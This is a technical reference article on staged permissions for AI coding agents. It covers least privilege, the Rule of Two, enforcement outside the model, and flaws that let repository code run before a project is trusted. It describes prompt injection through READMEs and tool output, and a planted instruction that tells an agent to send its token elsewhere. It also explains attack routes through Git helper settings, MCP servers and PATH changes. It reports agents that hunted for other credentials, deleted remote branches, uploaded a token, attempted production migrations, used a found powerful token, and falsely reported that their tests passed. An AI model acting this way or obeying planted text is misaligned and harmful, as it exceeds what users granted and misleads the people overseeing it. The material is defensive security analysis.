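# Staged permission models for AI coding agents working on unfamiliar codebases

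## Coding agents, their access and unfamiliar code

A coding agent does software work by combining a language model with a program called a harness. The model only produces text, which the harness turns into actions such as reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Copilot CLI from GitHub, which all run in a developer's terminal.

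An agent usually starts with the same access as the person who launched it. A staged permission model gives it little access at first and adds more only when stated conditions are met. This matters most when the codebase is new to both the agent and its user, because neither has yet worked out what the code does when it runs or what it connects to.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and its own standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer to the user. A single request can lead to hundreds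 of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The user named no files or commands. In this sequence, the agent runs the project's tests before it has read the source, so it executes whatever code the project's authors put there.

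The harness handles every request from the model before it takes effect, so it can refuse an action, ask a person about it, or run it in a restricted environment. The model's input has no such barrier. Whatever a tool call returns becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, points out that the developer's wishes, the retrieved files and the tool output all end up in one sequence, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in material the agent reads (a file, a web page or the result of a tool call) that diverts the agent from the user's task.

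Three kinds of add-on extend the loop, and Anthropic's *Glossary* defines each of them for Claude Code:

- An MCP server is a helper program or remote service that gives the agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.
- A hook is a command or other handler that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. The model has no say in whether it fires.
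- An instruction file is a text file of project conventions that the agent reads at the start of a session. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are the common names.

A repository can carry the configuration for all three, so someone who clones it may receive new tools, automatic commands and standing instructions for the agent along with the source code. Restrictions on the agent may not cover these additions. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox (the operating system's limits on file and network access) applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

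### Why the agent can reach what the developer can

A coding agent gets broad access by default because of how operating systems start programs. On Linux, every process has a user ID and a set of group IDs, which the system checks when the process tries to open a file. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs. So when a developer starts the agent's harness from a terminal, and the harness starts a shell that starts a test runner, all of these processes normally run with the developer's IDs. A file check based on those IDs can't distinguish the developer reading a private file from a test script reading the same file.

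Inherited access is whatever a process can reach only because it runs under the developer's account. It includes files and, usually, command-line tools that the developer has logged in to a source host or cloud provider. GitHub warns that when automatic approval is on, Copilot can access the same files on the computer as the user and run any shell command the user can. Anthropic describes Claude Code's use of the terminal similarly.

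An agent's access is separate from who approves its actions, though the two are easily confused. A harness may ask the user before each command, or hand the decision to a second model, as Claude Code now does at the start of an interactive session. But unless something else confines it, an approved command runs with all the permissions of the account it runs under, so a person who approves "run the tests" has approved everything the tests do.

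A coding agent's undo feature does not cover everything the agent can access. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore an earlier version, but Anthropic says these snapshots don't cover databases, outside services or deployments.

How far a mistake can spread therefore depends more on how someone uses the agent than on which product they bought. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from a tool that completes the current line to an agent that starts maintenance work by itself. The same agent can work at different levels on the same day. At level 2, the agent proposes edits across files and a person accepts them, so a flaw can reach the repository. At level 3, it runs commands and installs packages, so a flaw can reach the developer's machine, a build server and any connected service. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished result,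 by which time a flaw may already have affected shared infrastructure or production.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar code

"Unfamiliar" covers two situations that call for rather different precautions.

One kind of unfamiliar code comes from a stranger, such as a take-home exercise for a job interview or a library found online. The author may be honest, careless or hostile, and the user has no good way to tell which before opening the project. Hostile code can do damage just by running in a test, a build step or an installation script. GitHub therefore tells users not to launch Copilot CLI in directories that may contain executable files they aren't sure they can trust. Taken literally, that advice rules out much of what people want an agent to do, including finding out what an unfamiliar project does.

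The text in an unfamiliar repository can also manipulate the agent. Jha and colleagues describe attackers who have no access to the developer's system and instead steer the agent through README files, code comments, issue descriptions or entire repositories they have written. Filtering out such text is harder in a repository than almost anywhere else, because documentation legitimately contains instructions. A README, for example, often includes commands for installing the project. Any detector has to judge which commands belong there and will sometimes be wrong. Defences that isolate untrusted material limit the harm without having to detect malicious text, but Jha and colleagues note that researchers have tested them mainly on general-purpose agent tasks, not on repositories.

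(Limits on access do not settle everything here. A stranger's repository can contain a plausible but subtly insecure example, with no instruction in it anywhere, and the agent may copy the flaw into the code it writes. That is a problem for code review.)

The other situation is an employer's own code, new to this user. A developer joins a team, clones its main service and asks the agent to get it running. Colleagues wrote and reviewed the code, and none of it is meant to deceive. But the newcomer and the agent don't know what long-standing team members know, for example that the "dev" database is the one the sales team uses for demonstrations, that three people push to the same branch, or that the default configuration points at a live service. The files may contain little of this information, so the agent has to guess from names, and the newcomer doesn't know enough to correct a wrong guess.

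Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of March 2026, describes incidents of this sort from an internal company log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations, which change the structure of stored data, against a production database. In a case adapted from the same log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. None of these incidents required an attacker. Anthropic does not report how well the engineers knew the code, so the incidents show that agents make such errors on a company's own systems but are only indirect evidence that unfamiliar code makes the errors more frequent, though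 it probably does.

The two situations overlap, since an employer's repository pulls in packages that strangers wrote and its issue tracker may be open to the public. But they differ in what the agent legitimately needs. An agent working on an interview exercise doesn't need the developer's cloud account, and the user can block access to it entirely with almost no downside. An agent working on an employer's service will eventually need the real source host and perhaps a running test environment, so someone has to decide which systems it can access and when.

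### Four causes of harmful action

The same Anthropic post gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first cause is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one of the post's examples, an agent hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it might use. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far an action reaches because it mistakes a shared resource for a test one, or someone else's branch for its own. The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this last cause in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

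The categories overlap. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion, the uploaded token and the attempted migration to overeagerness, but the branch deletion began with a misread instruction and could equally count as an honest mistake.

Unfamiliar code increases some of the four risks more than others. A stranger's repository raises the risk of prompt injection, because it exposes the agent to text by an unknown author from the start. An employer's repository mostly raises the risk of honest mistakes. Overeagerness probably gets worse in both, because a project new to the machine is full of obstacles (a missing token, a failing build, out-of-date documentation) that the agent may improvise to get around. This is an inference from the incidents, as Anthropic does not compare new and familiar projects. There is no similar reason to think that unfamiliar code gives a model goals of its own, but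 it does make odd behaviour from any cause harder to notice, because a user who does not know the project cannot easily tell which actions are odd.

Anthropic's remedy is to block the action, whatever the cause. Limiting access has an advantage over trying to make the model more careful or more suspicious, because it works without anyone having to know why the agent acted as it did.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

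Computer security calls this kind of limit the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their rules for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*. The first purpose they gave was to limit the damage from accident or error, which applies to the new employee's agent as well as to the hostile repository.

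A program that formats source code, for example, needs to read and write the source files but needs no network connection or cloud login. Without those, the worst it can do if it goes wrong is spoil some files, which version control can restore. The 1975 paper, summarised in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, has a companion rule that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. The designer starts with no access and adds what the program needs, instead of allowing everything and trying to list what is dangerous.

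The principle is awkward to apply to coding agents because it assumes that someone knows what the job needs. A designer can list what the layout program needs in advance, but an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. A request to fix a login bug may turn out to need two source files or a running identity service. Granting enough access for every possibility brings back the problem of inherited access, while granting only enough for the easiest case leaves the agent unable to finish harder ones. Staged permissions address this by giving the agent enough access to look around at first, then more once it is clear what the task requires.

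The second old idea explains how a program can do harm with permissions that it properly holds. Hardy's short 1988 note, *The Confused Deputy*, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

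The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the person who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and there were sometimes legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy favoured using capabilities, references that each identify one file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the company would give it one for the statistics file, and the compiler would use each for its intended purpose.

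A coding agent that obeys a planted instruction is in the compiler's position. A stranger who writes an instruction into a README cannot read the developer's private files or push to the developer's repositories, but an agent that follows the instruction can do both. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise treat prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to gain the user's authority. They conclude that a system should check each tool call against what the user delegated, rather than rely on a broad credential that the agent received at the start. They argue from established principles and a reading of 89 sources, not from an experiment, and they list enforcement at the moment of the call among the main unsolved problems.

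A coding agent is in one respect more exposed than Tymshare's compiler, because it may follow instructions anywhere in the text it reads, while the compiler accepted a file name in one defined place.

In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong, without being changed, when the operators later gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Similarly, an agent that reads a stranger's README in an empty sandbox can do little harm with it, but it can do a great deal if it reads the same file after the developer has logged in to a cloud account. Each new grant (one permission, with its resource, permitted operation and lifetime) changes the risk of everything the agent was already doing. A staged permission model therefore needs to define what the agent can reach in its first minutes in a repository and what should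 change that access.

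## What makes up a staged permission model

A stage needs a fixed set of permissions, a condition for moving the agent up, and a list of events that move it back down. Most current coding agents offer permission settings without these rules for moving between stages, and a few have features that work like stages.

### Six dimensions of access

A label such as "read-only" leaves a lot open. In Codex's read-only mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Claude Code's plan mode also blocks edits, but Anthropic lets the agent run shell commands in it to explore. Neither name tells the user which files outside the project the agent can read. A definition of a stage therefore has to give a value for each of six dimensions:

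- Reading files: the folders that the agent, and any command it starts, can read, including any outside the project.
- Writing files: the folders it can change. Some files inside a project need more protection than others. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write in the project but keeps version-control data and Codex's own configuration folders read-only.
- Running code: nothing, a few known commands that only read, or the project's own build and tests.
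- Network: no connections, a list of named hosts, or the whole internet.
- Credentials: the tokens and logins that the agent holds, or can use through a credential broker (a service outside the sandbox that uses a credential on the agent's behalf).
- Effects outside the machine: pushes, messages, database changes and deployments.

The last dimension is needed because an outside effect requires a network and usually a credential, but controlling those two isn't always enough to prevent it. The same token often permits both reading an issue and closing it. An MCP server can also run outside the sandbox, so an agent whose own commands have no network access may still be able to change a remote service.

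Android Studio's agent divides permissions in nearly this way. Google's *Manage agent permissions* lists separate permissions for project files and outside folders, sensitive data such as credentials, web domains, shell commands and MCP servers. However, a broad grant such as "write files" also authorises every related sub-tool. This reduces the number of prompts but makes it harder for the user to tell what "Always allow" covers.

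Approval is separate from access, so it is not a seventh dimension, though the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. In Codex, for example, a user can approve a command that needs to run outside the sandbox. A staged model would treat this approval as a grant of access for that one command.

### Conditions for moving up and down

A person or program other than the agent should be able to check the condition for moving to a stage with more permissions. "The build fails because a named package is missing" is a better condition than "the agent has finished exploring" because someone can read the error, which also indicates what to grant. A missing package justifies access to a package registry, not to the developer's cloud account. Anthropic applies a similar rule in Claude Code. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, the agent's own judgement that the review has happened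 does not lift the restriction.

Moving down a stage can require less proof than moving up, because an unnecessary drop only interrupts the work. The obvious triggers are the end of the task, new commits that change code that runs automatically, an attempt to access something the stage doesn't allow, and text from a stranger arriving while the agent holds a credential. The harness should apply these drops itself, since a user busy with the task will probably forget.

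The table gives one possible set of stages. It is this reference's own synthesis, not a standard or a vendor's scheme, and nobody has tested it. Each row is a complete set of permissions, so an agent that moves to a new row loses any permission that row doesn't list. "None" under network still allows the harness's own connection to the model.

| Stage | Read | Write | Run | Network | Credentials | Outside effects | Condition for entry |
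|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Repository | Nothing | Search and listing | None | None | None | First opening |
| 2. Isolated work | Repository, installed tools | Disposable copy | Build and tests, in a sandbox | None | None | None | Sandbox is on; user accepts that project code will run |
| 3. Fetching | As stage 2 | Disposable copy | As stage 2 | Named registries and documentation sites | None | Downloads only | Work stops for lack of a named dependency |
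| 4. Test services | As stage 2 | Working copy | As stage 2 | Named test hosts | Short-lived, test environment only | Changes to test data | Its owner confirms that the environment is a test one |
| 5. Proposed changes | As stage 2 | Working copy | As stage 2 | Source host | One repository, no right to merge | New branch and pull request | A person has read the changes |
| 6. Supervised deployment | Release and its logs | Nothing | Deployment request only | Deployment service | The pipeline holds them, not the agent | One named release | A person approves this release |

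A later stage can also remove access. At stage 6 the agent can affect real customers, so it loses the ability to edit files or run arbitrary code, neither of which it needs to request a release.

Few tasks need all six stages. A take-home exercise from a stranger never needs to go past stage 3, while a change to an employer's service may go through all six. A documentation fix needs a pull request but no test database, so it can skip stage 4 if it meets the condition for stage 5. Each move up interrupts someone, and a user who tires of the interruptions may switch to full access, which is worse than a simpler scheme that people keep using. A small team might therefore reasonably merge stages 2 and 3.

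### What current products offer

Claude Code's permission modes look like a ladder. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

- Manual lets only reads run without asking.
- Accept-edits adds file edits and common filesystem commands inside the project.
- Plan lets the agent explore and propose changes before it edits anything.
- Auto sends most other actions to an action classifier, a model that allows or blocks them in place of a human approver.
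- Don't-ask refuses anything that the user has not approved in advance.
- Bypass runs nearly everything.

But the user can cycle through most of these modes at any time with a keystroke, in the order the program sets, and switching to auto needs no confirmation. The modes set how often the harness prompts the user for approval. They mostly don't limit what a command can reach once it runs, which depends on the sandbox.

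From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an availability limit prevents it. In September 2026, Anthropic's table of common setups suggested Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. A user who follows that advice on a newly cloned repository first has to switch from auto mode to Manual.

Some of the rules around the modes resemble conditions for moving between stages. A repository's own settings file cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so an unfamiliar project cannot promote the agent that way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness automatically pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving a single prompt resumes auto mode.

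Codex has two separate controls. The sandbox mode (read-only, workspace-write or full access) sets what a command can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's common policies are to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when leaving the sandbox, or never to ask. These too are settings that the user can combine and change freely. For example, a tight sandbox with no prompts lets an agent read a project and answer questions unattended.

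According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may start in a read-only stage that lasts until the user explicitly trusts the folder, depending on the setup. Codex also recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for the rest. Version control makes edits easier to undo, but this rule fits unfamiliar code less well because a newly cloned hostile repository is under version control too.

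The cloud version of Codex, which runs each task in two phases, has the clearest example of a true stage. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets that the user has configured. The platform then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. The model can't reverse this change. This mainly protects against the agent's own actions, though. A malicious package's installation script could presumably still misuse a secret during setup, when it also has network access.

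The editor VS Code has a restricted mode for folders the user has not trusted, and products built on it or used alongside it have their own versions. Snowflake's *Security* describes one, still in preview, in its desktop agent CoCo Desktop. In an untrusted folder, the program blocks the agent's chat and disables the project's hooks, MCP servers and prompt files, but the user can still edit files and use the terminal. The restricted mode in Posit Assistant, an agent for data analysis, is less restrictive. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* says that the agent can work in this mode but must ask about everything, and that the program does not load the project's memory files. Both modes count as stages because the program applies the restriction automatically and a decision about trust ends it.

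A weakness of CoCo Desktop's version is that, after the user trusts a folder, a later commit can change what they agreed to without returning the folder to restricted mode. This can happen because most configuration sources in a trusted folder, including skills and hooks, reload silently when their files change.

Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, has an option to trust a folder for a single run, after which the trust expires automatically, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. This trust controls only whether the project's configuration loads. Users separately choose among four approval profiles, which they can switch at any time. The default profile approves file edits automatically, although Mistral recommends a stricter one for exploring an unfamiliar codebase.

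Snowflake also separates five trust boundaries, each with its own approval: the workspace, the permission mode, added plugins and servers, network domains, and credentials. These are closer to the six dimensions than to stages, since the user need not settle them in a particular order. Usefully, trusting a folder does not also open the network. The boundaries are not equally strong, however. The experimental sandbox covers terminal commands but not file edits, database queries or calls to MCP servers.

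### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick check that a designer can apply to any stage. It names three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. A serious attack usually requires hostile text to reach the agent, direct it to something valuable, and cause an action that sends it out or damages it, so removing any one of these steps usually stops the attack.

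An agent has property A as soon as it reads a stranger's repository, which leaves two combinations it can use without supervision. With A and C, it can build, edit and download as long as it can't reach anything sensitive, as at stages 2 and 3 in the table. With A and B, it can read private material but has no network or write access. For example, it could compare a stranger's library with the company's own code and report to the user. From stage 4 onwards, an agent with a stranger's text in its context has all three properties and needs supervision.

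Meta allows an agent to change combinations within a session. In its example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then a one-way switch turns off communication before the agent reaches internal systems. This is a small staged model, since the agent gives up one permission to get another. The switch doesn't remove property A, because the text from the internet is still in the agent's context.

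Meta's own example for an employer's code is an internal coding agent with B and C. It can change some production systems but takes in only data that has passed an authorship filter. Such filtering can be difficult. For example, one commentator, in notes on Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks how an email agent could tell untrusted spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. A company repository poses the same problem because it holds third-party packages alongside private code, and anyone may be able to write in the issue tracker.

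The Rule of Two is also narrow. An agent with only B and C satisfies it but can still make errors like those in Anthropic's incident log, which involved no attacker. Meta says the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

The combination of A and C is not always safe either. An agent with no private data can still destroy uncommitted work. It can also plant malicious code in a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where the script inherits all of the developer's access. The rule applies to properties within a single session, but this attack spans two. Stages 2 and 3 therefore confine writing to a disposable copy, and a person should read the changes before they leave it.

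The properties are also too broad to set permissions by, since B covers both a read-only token for one test database and an administrator's login to production. "Change state" is vague as well. The same commentator raises the case of an agent with a persistent scratch pad, whose changes to its own memory could affect what it does later. Taken literally, the phrase also includes editing a file in an empty container, so almost no coding task would be possible without C. The rule helps exclude a dangerous combination, but a designer still needs the six dimensions to decide what to grant.

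### Enforcement outside the model

If a stage exists only as text in the agent's instructions, the model can misread it, and a planted instruction can contradict it. Anthropic states that Claude Code's harness enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file affects what the agent tries to do but not what the harness allows.

A restriction stated in conversation is an intermediate case in auto mode. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, even ones its default rules would permit. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

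Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, the classical principle that a system should check every access attempt as it happens. A harness can check each tool call, but it can't always determine what a command will do. Mistral warns that Vibe's shell tools check only the paths written in a command, not paths that a script constructs as it runs. At stage 1, the harness's checks may be enough. From stage 2 on, the agent runs the project's code, so the operating system or a container has to enforce the limits on file and network access.

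In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) aimed to measure the difference between written rules and enforcement. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small web applications with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts, so the study does not measure what the prompts would have stopped.

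All the agents except Gemini CLI, whose prepaid credit ran out, also met four boundaries that Dhuri had built:

- A service refuses a request, but the documentation mentions an old route marked "do not use".
- The job's token does not work, while a more powerful token and a destructive administrative route are within reach.
- Text in the project or in a service's reply tells the agent to send its token elsewhere.
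- A file recommends an invented package that the task does not need.

Each boundary had five repositories, giving 15 runs under each of the three conditions. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri could place a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a simple filter with no model in it. It blocked and logged requests on a fixed list.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs (3 of 45 with no file and 2 of 45 with the rules file). The gate blocked all 11 of these requests. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, though the service refused them in 3 of those 7. Under Dhuri's stricter definition of a crossing, which also covers the package test, 4 of 60 neutral-file runs counted as crossings.

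These figures support the gate but provide little evidence about the rules file. At the three service boundaries, Dhuri's script mistakenly put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run without it. The data therefore can't show whether the file would have changed how often agents crossed the boundaries without the gate, which the comparison was meant to test. The sample was also too small. Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for any verdict, and 15 runs with no crossings in either condition are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. OpenCode made all five blocked attempts, so the count mostly describes one agent. The applications were tiny, and one person wrote the tests and judged the results.

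The rules file may have had some effect. In all five runs without a file, and in four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. With the rules file, it tried once to use a found token, and the gate stopped it. Dhuri treats this as something to test again, because five runs are too few to prove much. Other work Dhuri cites suggests that written rules influence agents but work better with enforcement. ContextCov, a system that turns such rules into checks outside the model, reached 88.3 percent compliance, compared with 67.0 percent for the same rules in the prompt alone.

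The rules file also unexpectedly lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0 to 67.7 percent, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex had applied an ambiguous rule to parts of the application where the task did not ask for it, which was a defensible reading. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and its own tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. An agent's report that its tests pass is therefore weak grounds for moving it to a higher stage.

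The gate blocked only what Dhuri had listed in advance. Nobody can list every harmful request in an unfamiliar project, so a stage should list what it allows and refuse the rest. Without such a list, it is easy to miss something. Dhuri's own set-up left API keys for four AI vendors in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four while listing its environment. No agent used another vendor's key, but none needed access to one.

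## Deciding whether to trust a project on first opening

An agent at the first stage in the table above would read the repository and run nothing from it. Current agents often begin with more than that. Between the moment a user opens a folder and the moment the model receives its first prompt, the harness does several things on its own, and repository content can influence most of them. The usual order is:

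1. The user starts the agent in a folder, or selects the folder in a desktop application.
2. The harness inspects the folder, typically by running Git, the version-control program, to find the current branch and any changed files.
3. The harness shows a trust dialog. Accepting it gives the folder project trust, so the folder's own configuration can take effect.
4. The harness loads that configuration, which may include permission rules, environment settings and hooks.
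5. The harness starts the programs that the configuration calls for, such as MCP servers.
6. The user sends a prompt, and the model begins to choose actions.

Approval prompts for single actions take effect only at step 6, because they cover actions the model initiates. A program that starts at step 2 or 5 can inherit all of the developer's access before the model has done anything.

### Code that runs before the dialog

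Git can speed up its search for changed files by running a helper program named in a configuration file inside the repository's .git folder. Whoever prepared that folder can therefore choose a program that Git will run during a routine status check.

Coding agents make such checks when they open a folder. On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published a set of resulting flaws under the name GitSpawn. Paddo's blog post *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026) explains that the usual protections don't help because the harness's own code starts Git. The helper therefore runs outside the sandbox, with no approval prompt and no model involved.

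Manifold found eight such flaws in seven command-line agents. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, and paddo give the timing and the state of the fixes when Manifold retested:

| Agent | When repository code could run | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Main path fixed in 2.1.196; a second path still open in 2.1.252 |
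| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Before the user had logged in | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | At the first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Codex CLI | While collecting information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor CLI | During start-up | Fixed |
| goose | During start-up | Fixed in 1.44.0 |

An ordinary clone does not carry the dangerous setting, because Git writes a new configuration file on the receiving machine. The attack works only if the repository arrives as files with its .git folder intact, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or through a synced folder. A client's codebase sent for review, a contractor's handover or a job applicant's coding exercise can arrive this way. Heaton advises cloning where possible, and otherwise reading the repository's Git configuration before opening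 it. He also recommends turning the setting off in the user's global Git configuration, but this gives limited protection because a repository's own value overrides the global one.

Cloning is not a complete defence either. Manifold had earlier found a flaw in Cursor that could be exploited through an ordinary tracked file, which a clone includes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the flaw was in a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. The feature makes a fresh copy of the project and then runs a set-up step, which took its instructions from the repository before the user had trusted it. Cursor fixed the flaw three days after the report but closed the report as "informative", meaning no security impact, and published no advisory.

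OpenAI was more open about Codex, publishing three records on 1 September in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the helper setting, and in it OpenAI warns that an attacker's code could read, change or delete the user's files and use other resources available to the account. The other two records concern different Git settings in Codex Desktop. In one of these cases, described in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), an attacker's program could run as soon as the user opened a workspace, with no trust prompt. An outside researcher reported that flaw on 2 June, and OpenAI has since corrected it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

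Heaton found no report of anyone exploiting the GitSpawn flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*, which covers the third OpenAI record, likewise listed no known exploitation as of 1 December. The flaws were not hard to find, though. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so other researchers had already found the same flaws.

VS Code dealt with this problem in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code did something similar in November 2025, when version 2.0.34 moved its status check to after the dialog, but Manifold found the early check back in version 2.1.193. Anthropic's later fix, as paddo describes it, removes dangerous settings each time the program calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git then has to do the same. A cloud review command failed to remove one setting, which Manifold has not named, and this was the second path in the table.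 (paddo tested the original path in version 2.1.259 and found it closed, though only in the agent's non-interactive mode.)

Blocking settings one at a time can also leave some routes open. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop Git client, used with coding assistants, whose developers had closed four risky routes but left a fifth open and noted it in a code comment. A file inside the repository selects the program for that route file by file, so no fixed list of settings can cover it. GitLab found the same class of flaw in several widely used agents and observed that each vendor tends to fix only the flaw behind its own last incident. Running no Git commands before the dialog removes the whole class from step 2, and the only drawback is that the user has to wait to see the branch name.

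### What users see in the dialog

The dialog gives the user a first chance to refuse. According to Averlon's *CVE-2025-61260*, Codex 0.23.0 and earlier loaded a project's configuration, including its MCP servers, and ran the commands in it without asking the user to confirm.

In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared the dialogs of four command-line agents. All four started the project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted, and all four had acceptance as the default, so pressing Enter was enough. Each server then ran as an ordinary program with all of the user's access, whether or not the model ever used it. The dialogs differed in how much they told the user:

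| Agent | Warning about MCP servers | Lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI has the most informative dialog, but Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google is deprecating it.

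Until version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code, and a third choice, to trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the dialog instead showed the question "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI says the dialog no longer mentions code execution, which is slightly unfair because the note mentions executing files. Its objection to the word "here" is stronger, because an MCP server can read anything the user can, including private keys and other projects.

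Adversa AI also found that Claude Code let a project's own settings files approve its MCP servers in advance, so a stranger could supply a server and approve it in the user's place. Anthropic had been stricter about bypass mode, in which the agent's own tools run without asking for permission. If a project's settings specified that mode, the user saw a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. Adversa AI considers the MCP settings more dangerous than bypass mode because a server starts without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

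Adversa AI wants Claude Code to accept advance approvals of MCP servers only from the user or an administrator, to show a separate MCP dialog that defaults to refusal, and to ask once about each new server. An organisation can already turn off advance approvals through centrally managed settings that a repository cannot override, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he had not often seen this done. On a build server, where nobody is present to answer, the trust dialog does not appear.

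### Between the dialog and the first prompt

After the user chooses to trust the project, the harness loads its configuration and starts its helpers. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined this stage in Codex and Claude Code and found a way to run repository code in each without a model response or an approved shell command.

In Codex, the researchers used an MCP server. A project can define one that runs locally, and Codex started it as soon as the project was trusted.

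In Claude Code, a project's settings could change environment variables for the session, including the list of folders the operating system searches for programs. Claude Code called Git by name at start-up, so a repository could change that list to make it run a substitute program stored in the repository. The session then continued normally, and the user saw no sign of the substitution.

Datadog Security Labs chose these routes because they avoid hooks, which already attract attention from reviewers and which Codex now places behind a second decision. OpenAI built that protection up over three versions:

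- Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks or execution policies from untrusted projects.
- Version 0.129.0 began to record a hash, or fingerprint, of each command hook's exact definition, and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed that definition. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt.
- Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up.

Fingerprinting hook definitions prevents a new or altered definition from running silently. But the fingerprint covers only the definition, which may just point to a script elsewhere in the repository. If someone rewrites that script, the fingerprint stays the same, and the user's earlier approval carries over to code they have never seen. MCP servers don't get a second review.

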